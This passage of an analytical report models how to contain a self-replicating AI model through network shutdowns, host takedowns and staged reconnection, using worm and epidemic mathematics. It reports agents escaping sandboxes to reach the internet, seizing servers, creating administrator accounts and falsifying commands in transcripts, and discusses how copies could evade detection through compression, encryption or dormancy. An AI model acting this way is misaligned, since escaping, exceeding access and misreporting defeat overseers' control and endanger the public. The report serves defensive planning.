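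A model that copies itself to escape control counts as an adversarial case, for which the response is slower. Automating the national cut would save hours, but it would also let a hostile government, or the model itself, black out a country by faking the trigger. Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much harm. He makes a possible exception if officials can no longer act at all.

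Automation makes more sense at a single data centre. A switch that wrongly blocks an unexplained transfer of several terabytes of weights does little harm, since an engineer can approve the transfer an hour later.

### What a day without the internet costs

Published estimates for a day's shutdown can differ by a factor of ten for the same country, because they count different things.

The simplest way to estimate a shutdown's cost is to multiply a day's economic output by the share that comes from the digital economy. Darrell West of Brookings used a version of this method in 2016 and estimated that a year of shutdowns cost at least $2.4 billion. For the United States, with an economy of roughly $30 trillion a year and a digital share of about 10 percent, this method gives about $8 billion a day. Deloitte, also in 2016, estimated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a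 day for every 10 million people, which comes to about $800 million a day for the United States.

The first method assumes that the whole digital sector stops and that nobody makes up the lost work later. It also leaves out losses outside the digital economy, such as those of a factory that can't order parts. NetBlocks' online calculator draws on West's work and on a method developed for African countries that includes effects lasting beyond the shutdown, such as lost investor confidence. The Internet Society's calculator, NetLoss, uses a statistical model and estimates effects on employment and foreign investment as well as output.

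Annual totals also depend on which shutdowns the estimators include. Top10VPN, which reviews privacy software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, estimates that major government shutdowns cost $19.7 billion in 2025, up from $7.7 billion in 2024. Russia accounted for more than half of the 2025 figure. Most of these shutdowns were regional or limited to mobile service, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of a full national shutdown, and none of these estimation methods counts deaths.

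### The Rogers outage

Early on 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of Rogers, one of Canada's three largest carriers, lost service, many of them for about 26 hours. During the sixth of seven stages in an upgrade, staff had removed a filter from some routers that limited the number of routes reaching the core of the network. Rogers had lowered its assessment of the risk because the earlier stages had gone well. Without the filter, the core routers received more routes than they could handle and crashed within minutes. Both mobile and fixed services failed because Rogers ran them over the same core.

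Xona Partners, a consultancy that examined the outage for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that Rogers needed 14 hours to identify the cause. Rogers engineers normally managed the routers remotely over the network that had crashed, so they had to travel to the equipment. Many also used Rogers for their phones and internet. A few had SIM cards from rival carriers, which Rogers had obtained for emergencies.

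Many customers couldn't call 911. A phone with no signal normally uses any available network for an emergency call, but Rogers' masts still had power, so phones stayed connected to a network that couldn't complete the call. Emergency alerts in Saskatchewan, including tornado warnings, didn't reach Rogers phones either. Two rival carriers offered to help, but Rogers couldn't access the customer records it needed to move people to their networks, and doubted that any competitor could handle the extra traffic.

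Debit payments failed across Canada because Interac, which runs the country's debit network, relied on Rogers. The failure affected even shops and customers whose own connections were working.

NetBlocks measured a drop of about a quarter in Canada's connectivity during the outage and estimated the loss at C$142 million, just under 2 percent of the country's daily economic output. Multiplying that loss by four would almost certainly underestimate the loss from a national shutdown, because most of the alternatives people had during the outage, such as borrowing a neighbour's connection or paying by credit card, would fail too.

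A country that depends more on cloud services would probably lose more from a shutdown, and sooner. Many hospitals, shops and offices can't open their own records unless a distant server confirms who is logging in. In October 2025, a DNS fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging services and government websites in several countries for much of a day. Cutting a country's international connections would have similar effects on services that rely on servers abroad, even if every domestic network kept working.

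Losses after the first day are much less certain. Rogers and Amazon both restored service within about a day, before shops would have run short of stock or employers missed a payday. Afghanistan and Iran have gone without internet access for longer, but their economies depend far less on the cloud. A responder could warn hospitals in advance, which Rogers had no chance to do. Planned exemptions could also reduce the harm, but a copy of the model might use any exempted connection.

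### Acting before the evidence is in

Suppose a developer sees a large unexplained transfer of weights to a foreign server. The model may have copied itself there, or an engineer may have moved the file without telling the security team. Waiting a day might show which happened, but if the model had escaped and was spreading at the Toronto worm's average rate, the number of copies would grow by about 55 percent in that day.

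A cut is worth making if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the threat is real, exceeds its cost. A three-day national cut at $8 billion a day costs $24 billion. If it would prevent $240 billion of harm, it would be justified when the threat is more than 10 percent likely to be real. If it would prevent only half as much harm because many copies were already abroad, that threshold would rise to 20 percent. Disconnecting one server might cost a few thousand dollars, so a much weaker suspicion would be enough.

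A shutdown is certain to do harm, but its benefit is uncertain because officials can only guess how much damage an escaped model would do. Someone who wants a shutdown for other reasons can inflate that estimate to justify one. The risk of such abuse is a large part of the human-rights objection to creating these powers at all. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that governments should never impose blanket shutdowns. In August 2011, San Francisco's rail operator turned off mobile service in some of its stations for three hours to disrupt a protest, though there was no more serious emergency. Brookings warned in 2020 that a president could cite foreign interference to justify using section 706 around an election.

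In 2020, Rand Paul joined Democrats and Republicans in proposing to repeal section 706, arguing that no president "should have the sole power" over communications, according to Reason's *Rand Paul, Tulsi Gabbard, Thomas Massie, Ron Wyden Join Forces*. Repeal would remove the risk of misuse, but in an emergency officials would have to improvise or interpret another law broadly.

The argument for preparing narrower powers is that broad ones already exist and nobody has planned how to use them carefully. RAND's participants wanted a detailed plan before a crisis, and said the United States had neither thought one through nor built the means to carry it out. A narrower law could let an official order a named hosting company to isolate particular machines, or order the networks that connect it to the internet to block particular addresses. The order could expire after two or three days unless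 a judge renewed it, and the government could compensate customers it cut off by mistake.

Written limits may not work, however. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the government must publish its shutdown orders and may not suspend the internet indefinitely. The government adopted the 15-day limit later that year. Access Now still counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2024, more than in any other country except Myanmar. The officials who review India's orders work for the governments that issue them, which is a good reason to have a court review them instead.

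## Estimating whether a cut comes soon enough and reaches far enough

Even a lawful shutdown order can come too late or miss too many copies. Computer scientists studied the same problem after the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours on 19 July 2001. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated that outbreak to find out how quickly networks would have had to react to contain it, and how many would have had to take part.

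### Containing Code-Red in a simulation

Their model divides vulnerable machines into infected and uninfected ones. The infected share, i, grows at the rate β × i × (1 − i), where β is the number of new victims an infected machine finds per hour while almost all the others are still uninfected. In the simulation, each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among those addresses, each infected machine at first found a new victim about every 20 minutes. The number of infected machines doubled about every 14 minutes, because new victims started searching too. Growth slowed once most of the vulnerable machines the worm reached were already infected.

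Moore and colleagues compared two ways to contain the worm. With address blacklisting, machines ignore any machine whose address is on a shared list of infected ones. With content filtering, they drop any packet containing a recognisable piece of the worm's code, whichever machine sent it. The goal was to keep infections to 1 percent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, in at least 95 percent of simulated outbreaks. Blacklisting achieved this if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, and filtering if it was under two hours.

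Blacklisting has less time to work than content filtering because it must identify each infected machine separately, before that machine infects another. Content filtering needs only one sample of the worm to block every infected machine at once.

Those results assume that everyone takes part. The researchers also tested partial participation, using a map of the 11,582 autonomous systems in the routing tables that day. When customer networks in three-quarters of these systems filtered traffic, the worm could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. When only the 40 largest carriers filtered traffic, infections stayed below 5 percent, because 98 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines ran through those carriers.

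A worm ten times faster could have infected 18 percent of vulnerable machines however quickly the 100 largest carriers blocked it. Those carriers covered 98.9 percent of the paths, so 1.1 percent of the worm's attempts would still get through. Such a worm doubles every 83 seconds when nothing blocks it, and with the carriers blocking it, it would double about every two hours, or 11 times in a day.

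### What has changed since 2003

Arnold and colleagues' work on cloud companies shows that the largest carriers are no longer on nearly every network path. Filtering at 100 carriers would therefore miss more traffic today than it once would have, especially traffic between data centres.

Content filtering has also become harder. Moore and colleagues noted that filtering would work no better than blacklisting against a worm that changes its code for every victim, and the Toronto worm worked out a separate attack for each machine. A file of weights changes less, but most internet traffic is now encrypted, so a carrier usually can't tell which file is passing through. The 20-minute result for blacklisting is therefore the better guide to an escaped model. It means responders have to cut off each copy, on average, before it makes another.

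Research on COVID-19 suggests leaving a wider margin. In *Respect the Unstable*, Pates, Ferragut and colleagues (2022) studied contact tracing, in which health workers find and isolate infected people, and concluded that the delay before isolation should be at most a quarter of the disease's doubling time. With a longer delay, a single missed case can set off many more. In one simulation, the disease doubled every three and a half days and tracers isolated 80 percent of cases. Tracing with a one-day delay contained the outbreak. With a two-day delay, the outbreak grew tenfold before it was contained, and with a five-day delay it spread much as it would have without tracing.

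By that rule, responders would have about 13 minutes to isolate each copy of a model that doubled every 54 minutes, and 18 hours if it doubled every three days. Unlike infected people, copies also don't recover. In Pates and colleagues' formula, tracers have to isolate a larger share of cases when recovery is slower, and 100 percent of them when there is no recovery. Any group of copies that responders can never find will keep multiplying.

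### How many copies exist when a measure takes effect

Let T be the doubling time and d the reaction time, counted from the first outside copy. One copy becomes two after T and four after 2T, so after d there are 2^(d/T) copies.

| Doubling time | After 6 hours | After 1 day | After 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes | 102 | 107 million | Machines run out | Machines run out |
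| 38 hours | 1.1 | 1.5 | 80 | About 500,000 |
| 3 days | 1.1 | 1.3 | 10 | 1,024 |

The 54 minutes come from the Palisade chain in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the 38 hours come from the Toronto worm, and the three days are an assumption for household devices. Using 54 minutes as a doubling time overstates how fast the chain grew, because it gained only one copy per hop. The number of copies would have doubled every 54 minutes only if every earlier copy had also kept finding new targets at the same pace.

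Failed attempts slow growth further. If every attempt takes 54 minutes and one in three succeeds, as in Palisade's first-hop trials of that model, the doubling time is about 2.7 hours, not counting the time spent finding a suitable machine.

### What removing copies achieves

If responders remove a share c of the copies all at once, the remaining copies take T × log2(1/(1 − c)) to return to the original number, where T is the doubling time. Removing half the copies sets them back by one doubling time, removing 90 percent by 3.3, and removing 99 percent by 6.6.

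Past takedowns would have done little to delay an AI model that was copying itself. In its first four days, the operation against the Qakbot botnet cleaned at most one in seven of the infected computers. If the model's copies doubled every three days, they would make up a loss of that size in 16 hours.

### What blocking copying attempts achieves

A network cut does not remove existing copies. If it blocks a share b of copying attempts, the number of copies keeps growing at 1 − b times its former rate, and the doubling time lengthens from T to T/(1 − b). The table compares removing copies with blocking copying attempts.

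| Share removed or blocked | Delay from removal, T = 54 minutes | Delay from removal, T = 3 days | New doubling time with blocking, T = 54 minutes | New doubling time with blocking, T = 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 3 days | 1 hour 48 minutes | 6 days |
| 90% | 3 hours | 10 days | 9 hours | 30 days |
| 99% | 6 hours | 20 days | 3¾ days | 300 days |
| 99.9% | 9 hours | 30 days | 37 days | 8 years |

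Blocking works only while the block lasts, although it looks much stronger than removal in the table. To prevent as much growth as removing 90 percent of the copies once, a 90 percent block has to last 3.7 doubling times, which is 11 days if T is three days. A 48-hour shutdown like Afghanistan's would be much too short.

The formula also assumes that a blocked attempt takes a copy as much time as a successful one. If copies notice a block immediately and switch to an open path, the effective value of b will be much lower than the share of paths that responders closed. The share of traffic that a shutdown stops is a poor estimate of b for the same reason.

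### Borders

A national cut blocks a share b of attempts to cross the border, but copies inside the country keep doubling with the same doubling time T. The number of successful crossings therefore returns to its old level after T × log2(1/(1 − b)). The formula for removing copies thus also gives the delay before a model reaches another country.

Influenza fits this pattern. In 2009, air travel to and from Mexico fell by about 40 percent after the alert over a new strain of flu. *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* (Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues, 2011) estimated that this delayed the disease's arrival in other countries by less than three days on average, and that a 90 percent reduction would have delayed it by about two weeks. *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza* (Mateus, Otete and colleagues, 2014)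 reviewed 23 studies and found no evidence that travel restrictions could contain influenza within an area. In one of those studies, a simulation, stopping 90, 99 and 99.9 percent of imported cases delayed the spread by 11.5, 23 and 35 days. Each tenfold reduction in the cases that got through added about 12 days, as the formula predicts.

A border cut that stops 99.9 percent of crossings would give other countries about another month before a copy arrives if the number of copies doubles every three days, or another nine hours if it doubles every 54 minutes. The cut would not help a country that already has a copy.

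### When the number of copies falls

Removing copies once only delays their growth. For their number to fall, responders have to remove more than half of them in every doubling time, because the rest will double in that time. Blocking copying attempts gives responders longer to do this. If 90 percent of attempts are blocked, a doubling time of 54 minutes becomes nine hours.

*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another, shows what happens when responders fall short of this rate. Its agents pass on messages, not weights, but the arithmetic is the same. Without intervention, the infection would multiply roughly three- to fivefold in each round of contacts. Even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents every round, it would keep growing until it settled at between a third and three-fifths of all agents.

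Responders can also run out of staff. Pates and colleagues show that when tracers can handle only a fixed number of cases at once, an outbreak above a certain size grows almost as if nobody were tracing. If responders can remove 100 copies a day and the copies double every three days, they can contain an outbreak of up to about 430 copies. Above that, new copies appear faster than responders can remove them. If the copies double every 54 minutes, the limit is five copies.

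### What the formulas leave out

**Suitable machines run out.** Growth would slow once copies had taken most of the machines they could reach and run on. The growth formula leaves out this limit, so at a doubling time of 54 minutes it gives more copies after ten days than there are atoms in the observable universe, by some estimates. Nobody knows how many suitable machines there are.

Early luck also affects how fast a worm or an escaped model spreads. Four hours into the simulated Code-Red outbreaks, the worm had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines on average, but 80 percent in the outbreaks that spread unusually fast. Moore and colleagues therefore planned for a bad case instead of the average one. An escaped model might also be unlucky in its first few attempts and never spread.

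**Connections are unevenly distributed.** Bajardi and colleagues found that a few airports with very many connections were a large part of why travel restrictions failed to contain flu. A data centre with thousands of chips and fast links could similarly help a model keep spreading despite network shutdowns. If responders found and disconnected that data centre early, though, they would remove a much larger share of the outbreak than its share of the machines.

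Copies may also adapt, so a measure that stops 90 percent of attempts on its first day may stop far fewer a week later. On several occasions, the Toronto worm changed its own code after a failed attempt. Guan and colleagues add that surviving copies can retake machines that defenders have cleaned. In some of Palisade's trials, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, though nobody had suggested it. A block on transfers between infected machines would not have stopped those downloads.

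### Three scenarios

The table applies the formulas to three kinds of model, under assumptions that favour the responders and assumptions that don't. An "A" marks an invented number. The other inputs come from experiments or past incidents, but they too might not hold in a real outbreak.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Reaction time | Copies by then | Share removed | Time to regain that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
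| Frontier-size model, favourable | 14 days (A) | 2 days (A) | 1 | All (A) | No regrowth |
| Frontier-size model, unfavourable | 2 days (A) | 10 days | 32 | 90% (A) | 7 days |
| Single-chip model, favourable | 7 days (A) | 2 days (A) | 1 | All (A) | No regrowth |
| Single-chip model, unfavourable | 2.7 hours | 10 days | 100,000, all suitable machines (A) | 90% (A) | At least 9 hours |
| Household model, favourable | 150 hours | 30 days (A) | 28 | 90% (A) | 3 weeks |
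| Household model, unfavourable | 28 hours | 60 days (A) | 10 million, all suitable devices (A) | One in seven | At least 6 hours |

#### A frontier-size model in a few data centres

A five-terabyte model needs at least 63 large chips per copy, so the 32 copies in the unfavourable case would occupy about 2,000 chips. The owners would probably notice that their chips were busy. Containment is most likely to work if hosting companies disconnect the machines and switch them off, and upstream networks cut off any company that refuses.

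Even in the unfavourable case, responders would have about three copies left to find and a week before there were 32 again. Logs from the disconnected machines might show where the remaining copies were.

Slowing the network would also help. At 100 megabits a second, one transfer takes more than four and a half days. If every data centre holding a copy limited its outgoing traffic to that speed from the start, and each copy could send only one file at a time, there would be four or five copies after ten days instead of 32.

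The result depends mainly on whether responders can reach every host. If one government protects a copy on its territory, faster action elsewhere won't remove it. Identifying the model also takes time. According to Booth, Hugging Face reported the July 2026 attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and five days passed between the two companies' announcements. If the copies doubled every two days, their number would grow almost sixfold in that time.

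#### A single-chip model on rented or hacked servers

In the favourable case, a copy takes a week to find each new machine, and the first host can stop the spread by switching off one server. In the unfavourable case, the model spreads to half of the 100,000 suitable machines in about 45 hours and to nearly all the rest within another day. A cut on the tenth day would then come a week too late to contain it. Only automatic blocking that data centres had set up beforehand would be fast enough.

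The Toronto worm's doubling time of 38 hours gives a result in between. It would produce about 80 copies in ten days. If responders then removed 90 percent of them, the worm would be back to 80 copies in five days. If they also blocked 90 percent of copying attempts, that would take 53 days, long enough to search for the remaining eight copies. Combining removal by hosts with route withdrawals therefore looks much better than either measure alone, as long as the withdrawals also stop copying within the affected networks or responders clean those networks first.

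This estimate depends on how long a copy takes to find another machine that it can break into and run on. Palisade's experiments didn't measure that time.

#### A small model on household devices

No one has yet shown that a small model can spread this way unaided, and if none ever can, there will be no such spread to contain. The doubling times in the table are Zhou and Freeman's shortest and longest estimates of the time needed to prepare one device.

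In the favourable case, responders find 28 copies after a month, and removing 90 percent of them sets the spread back three weeks. In the unfavourable case, the model takes control of half of the ten million suitable devices in 27 days, and responders don't act until a month later. Cleaning one in seven of the infected devices, as in the Qakbot operation, would then set the spread back only hours.

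Containment is most likely to work if internet providers block transfers between homes while manufacturers send out updates that remove the model. Cutting connections at the national border would do little, since most of a copy's potential targets could be in the same country.

The estimate depends most on the share of devices that responders can clean. The number of machines infected with Conficker halved only about every 18 months. If copies of the model doubled every three days and owners removed them no faster than they removed Conficker, providers would have to block about 99.5 percent of copying attempts to keep the number of copies steady. Automatic updates that cleaned half the devices every month would lower that to about 90 percent.

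### Whether to act now or prepare a wider measure

Reaction time usually matters more than coverage because the number of copies grows exponentially until the cut. If the number doubles every three days, starting from one copy, shortening the reaction time from 30 days to 15 reduces it from 1,024 to 32. Removing 97 percent of the copies on day 30 would have about the same effect.

This gives a rule for deciding whether to wait. Suppose responders can remove 90 percent of the copies today or prepare an operation that would remove 99 percent. Waiting leaves fewer copies only if the preparation takes less than 3.3 doubling times, which is ten days if T is three days and three hours if T is 54 minutes. If the model copies itself quickly, responders should use whatever measure is ready. If it copies itself slowly, they have time to bring in more hosts and countries first, as long as the copies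 don't notice the preparations.

A mistake about the doubling time can make this calculation badly wrong. If officials think the number of copies doubles every three days but it actually doubles every day and a half, one copy will become about a million after 30 days, instead of the 1,024 they expect.

Responders could estimate the doubling time by dating the copies from file records and network logs, then working out how many existed on each earlier day. This would be more reliable than using the number of copies found each day, which also rises as searching improves. The estimate would still miss copies on hosts that refused to share their logs, and a copy that controls its machine could alter the dates.

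## Reconnecting without letting copies return

A network cut gives responders time to remove copies while the copies can't easily spread. If responders reconnect without removing them, the danger returns at nearly full strength, much as Emotet came back in under ten months. Responders therefore have to destroy or disable the system, which Gruetzemacher calls "threat neutralization", before they lift the restrictions.

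A quiet network is poor evidence that officials have removed every copy, because the remaining copies may be dormant or running with nothing to connect to. Gruetzemacher expects officials would be strongly tempted to restore service at that point, because the harm from the shutdown grows every day. They could relieve some of the pressure by replacing one restriction with another, for example by restoring electricity but keeping the networks off.

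The surest method he considers is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the network and computing equipment. He doubts anyone would do either unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. In any lesser emergency, responders have to search their existing equipment for copies.

### Finding the machines that hold copies

Responders first use traffic records from before the cut to list the machines that received large transfers. The records can reveal a copy that has since gone dormant. They don't cover unlogged transfers inside a building, disks carried out by hand, or transfers made before the records begin.

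Compression makes large transfers harder to recognise. Davis Brown and colleagues reported in 2026 that a thief willing to accept slow decompression could shrink a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100. A model with five trillion weights takes up ten terabytes at two bytes each. If the method worked as well at that size, it would compress the file to 100 to 625 gigabytes, which could pass for a company's nightly backup.

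Comparing records can help organisations link related incidents. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen passwords and keys it had found in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after a break-in on its own systems, and its investigation had turned up the same account and an OpenAI server name. The companies used these matches to connect the two cases within a day, which was possible only because they could contact each other.

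Responders then search the listed machines' storage for the weights. Comparing the weights' values works better than matching file fingerprints, which miss converted files. Sally Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open models for a shared origin and correctly identified every related pair. Their tests also worked on models that had been trained further. But a scanner has to read the weights, so it would miss an encrypted copy.

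Even a developer searching its own machines can overlook a copy. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down the models related to the one behind the July attack and locked down their weights. Six days later it found another saved version still in use. OpenAI describes this version as "low-traffic", which may be why the first search missed it.

Unexplained chip and power use can reveal running copies that the first two searches missed. Sixty-three large AI chips at 700 watts each draw about 44 kilowatts, which would stand out in an office building but is less than 0.05% of the total in a 100-megawatt data centre. There, someone would have to compare each chip's activity with what the customer said it was doing. A single chip running a copy in a home draws about as much power as it would running a video game, and a dormant copy draws none.

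### Recognising a model that is running

A busy chip shows that something is running, but not which model. If responders can send the model questions, they can compare its answers with those of known models. Dario Pasquini and colleagues built a tool called LLMmap that told 42 model versions apart with more than 95 percent accuracy, using as few as eight questions. Those were ordinary models with no reason to disguise themselves, whereas an escaped model might recognise the test and change its answers.

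Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a statistical test of whether a service is running exactly the model it advertises. With about ten answers to each question, it typically detected altered versions 77 percent of the time. They also found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's models gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights. Legitimate companies evidently alter models too, so a model that matches the original poorly could still be a copy, and alteration alone isn't suspicious.

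Even encrypted network traffic can give clues about which model is sending it. Models usually send an answer a few characters at a time, and the rhythm varies with the model and the hardware. Saeif Alhazbi and colleagues used these timings to tell models apart, but the method needs a copy that is sending answers over a connection responders can watch, and there may be no such connection after the network is cut.

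False alarms would be a problem in a wide search. If a test wrongly flagged 5 percent of ordinary AI services, checking 20,000 of them would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If the test also flagged ten real copies, they would make up about 1 percent of the flagged services. The results could help investigators decide which machines to inspect first, but a flag alone wouldn't justify erasing a machine.

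Cooperating data centres could check which models their chips are running. *The Closing Window* cites early research on this, but the monitoring would have to extend to every small cluster able to run the model.

### Rebuilding suspect machines

Once investigators have saved the evidence, they should erase each suspect machine and reinstall its software from a clean source. This removes programs that a scan missed. It doesn't fix the weakness that let the copy in, and restoring an infected backup would bring the copy back.

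OpenAI encountered the first problem in July. On 5 July, its staff found that agents (models working through tasks with software tools) had taken over a shared server for software packages. The staff took the server offline and had a rebuilt one running early the next day. About 47 hours later, agents used the rebuilt server to reach the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. These were new agents on OpenAI's own machines, so nothing had survived the rebuild. OpenAI had restarted the evaluations while the models still behaved the same way and the server still had a weakness.

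Another failure occurred on 19 July, when agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used them to regain administrator control. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

A program with no weights of its own could use stolen passwords or keys to run a model on the developer's servers, and a search for weight files would not find it. Responders therefore have to replace every password and key that a copy might have seen, including those for machines that turned out to be clean.

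### Cleaning up without the network

Much of this work normally depends on the network that responders have just cut, so they need to prepare another way to do it before the emergency. Facebook's engineers learned this in 2021, when they locked themselves out of their own systems.

Contact between organisations is the easier part. The US government runs SHARES, a network of shortwave radio stations for use when telephones and the internet fail. Shortwave is far too slow to distribute software, but an operator could read out a file fingerprint, since a common kind is only 64 characters long. Organisations could send the scanning tool on a disk, with a digital signature that the recipient can check offline. Satellites could also broadcast updates one way, so copies on the receiving machines could not use the link to spread.

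Investigators may want AI help too. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, commercial AI services refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open model on its own hardware and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 events. A model stored locally would also have worked during a network shutdown.

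Past recoveries give some idea of how long the rebuilding takes. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days after the NotPetya malware struck in 2017. It nearly lost the directory that controlled access to its network. The only surviving copy was on a server in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the malware arrived, and staff flew the data to England.

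Ireland's health service took much longer. It shut down its systems after a ransomware attack on 14 May 2021, losing email and many phone lines as well. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but the service needed until September to restore 99 percent of its applications.

The largest test of repair by hand came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Many of them had to be fixed in person, and Microsoft released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick. Some owners also needed recovery keys for their encrypted disks, but had stored them on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of its Windows installations were back online within six days.

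That is far faster than the clean-up of Conficker, probably because a crashed computer is useless to its owner, while an infected one still works. A network cut could create a similar incentive if providers restored service only to customers whose machines had passed a scan. But in 2024 most people could still look up instructions online, and nobody was trying to undo the repairs.

### Reconnecting in stages

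Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a "safe mode" that limits their functions until responders have verified that the threat is gone. For a network, that could mean reconnecting a small group of cleaned machines, limiting how much data they can send, and watching for new transfers before adding the next group. In 2011, Egypt instead reconnected almost everything at once.

How long each stage should last depends on how fast copies spread. If one copy survives in the group and monitors are likely to notice once there are eight, reaching that number takes three doublings. That is just under five days at the Toronto worm's average rate and nine days if copies double every three days. At 150 hours per doubling, the slowest estimate for household devices, it takes nearly 19 days. A dormant copy may not spread during any of these periods, so detecting nothing during a stage is only weak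 evidence that no dormant copies remain.

Responders should also decide in advance what would make them disconnect a group again. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Pausing when uncertain is reasonable for an experiment or a small group of machines, but disconnecting a country on that basis would be expensive.

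OpenAI's restart shows why the stages should be small. In August, after a two-week pause, it resumed smaller training runs but kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

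OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the breach, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments and an effort to have the company's strongest models attack the barriers around those environments. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Responders could test a cleaned network the same way before reconnecting it, as long as they kept the testing models contained.

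### Proving that no copy left

Before removing the last restrictions, officials would want to know whether any copies remain outside. A search that finds nothing makes remaining copies less likely but can't rule them out. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that one hidden copy exists, and that a search would find it 90 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy exists falls to about 2.4 percent. A second search would lower that chance much further only if it covered places the first one missed. If there were ten hidden copies, each with an independent 90 percent chance of discovery, responders would find all ten only about a third of the time.

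The developer may be able to provide stronger evidence. After the July incident, some people argued publicly that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that its models hadn't copied themselves to someone else's machine, however unlikely that seemed. Others replied that developers usually keep weights on separate, better-guarded servers, so a model that escapes a test environment doesn't gain access to its own weights. That is a good reason to think a copy is unlikely, but OpenAI had also expected its test environment to be secure, and it took 11 days to notice that agents had reached the internet. In its 21 July notice and later updates, OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated, encrypted and restricted the research model, but doesn't address whether a copy had left.

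The agents' own records couldn't settle the question. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. They found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, where agents had made it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it saw altered the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Both accounts can be true if the logs accurately recorded a misleading command. METR also notes that its data missed a small fraction of the activity, and that it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

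Better evidence would come from equipment that the model can't control. A developer would need that equipment to record every access to the weights, including versions saved during training, and to measure how much data left the servers that held them. If that amount is smaller than the smallest usable version of the model, the weights can't have left over the network.

A strict limit on outgoing data makes that argument much easier. Suppose the servers holding the ten-terabyte model could send out only ten gigabytes a day in total, which is still enough for more than a billion words of text. The full file would take 1,000 days to leave. Compressing it by a factor of 16 would cut that to about two months, and a factor of 100 would cut it to ten days, so the developer would still have to examine what went out. Anthropic announced such limits in 2025. OpenAI's plans after the July incident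 include monitoring the volume of outgoing traffic and restricting it to approved destinations.

These records might satisfy the developer, but another government would have less reason to trust them. *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, and someone may have taken one before monitoring began. The developer might also deliberately keep a copy, which would be far easier than stealing one from outside. Even tamper-proof logs wouldn't rule out someone extracting the weights by measuring the hardware's physical signals.

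Countries that had cut their network links to one another would have to reconnect without proof that every copy was gone. They could agree beforehand to share transfer records, let foreign inspectors examine suspect data centres, and close a link again if copies reappeared. Without such an agreement, a country that had cleaned its own machines might stay disconnected from one that refused inspection.
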